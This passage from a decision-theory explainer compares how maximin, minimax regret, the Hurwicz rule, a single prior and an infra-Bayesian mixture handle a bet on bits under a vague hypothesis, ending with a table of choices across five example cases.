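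Suppose the agent can bet one unit on each of 10,000 odd bits and stops early only if it is 50 units down. Under the vague hypothesis, it loses at most 50. Under the informative one, the chance of ever being 50 down is less than 1 in 20,000, so the agent expects to gain about 1,000. This plan is better than never betting if the informative hypothesis has a weight above about 5%, even if that weight is too low to justify a single bet.

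Refusing to bet is most reasonable when the person offering the bet can also influence the bits. Maximin guards against this, but a range based on past bits would not. If the bet does not affect the bits, an agent that will see many more of them should test its hunch with small stakes. For a single bet, the stake should depend on whether the observer has good enough reasons to narrow the range, and those reasons cannot come from a decision rule.

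### The rules side by side

The table collects the choices in the five cases. For the infra-Bayesian mixture, "vague weight" means the weight on the hypothesis that allows anything.

| Rule | Meteor | Unused crop | Rain grant | Unchecked upper bound | Weak hunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Says goodbye | No change | Switches to ice cream | Keeps the status quo | No bet |
| Minimax regret | Works | Switches from rice to maize | No change | Share rises from 50% to 99% | Stakes 0.75 |
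| Hurwicz rule | Works if α is above 0.011 | No change | Switches if α is below 0.25 or above 0.75 | α needed for full adoption falls from 0.5 to 0.01 | Stakes 1 if α is above 0.25, otherwise 0 |
| Single prior | Works unless a meteor is over 98.9% likely | No change | No change | Depends on the probability of a huge benefit | Stakes 1 |
| Infra-Bayesian mixture | Works if the vague weight is below 98.9% | No change | Switches if the vague weight is above 50% | No effect, but sensitive to the lower bound | Bets once if the vague weight is below 9%, or tests the hunch over a long series if it is below about 95% |
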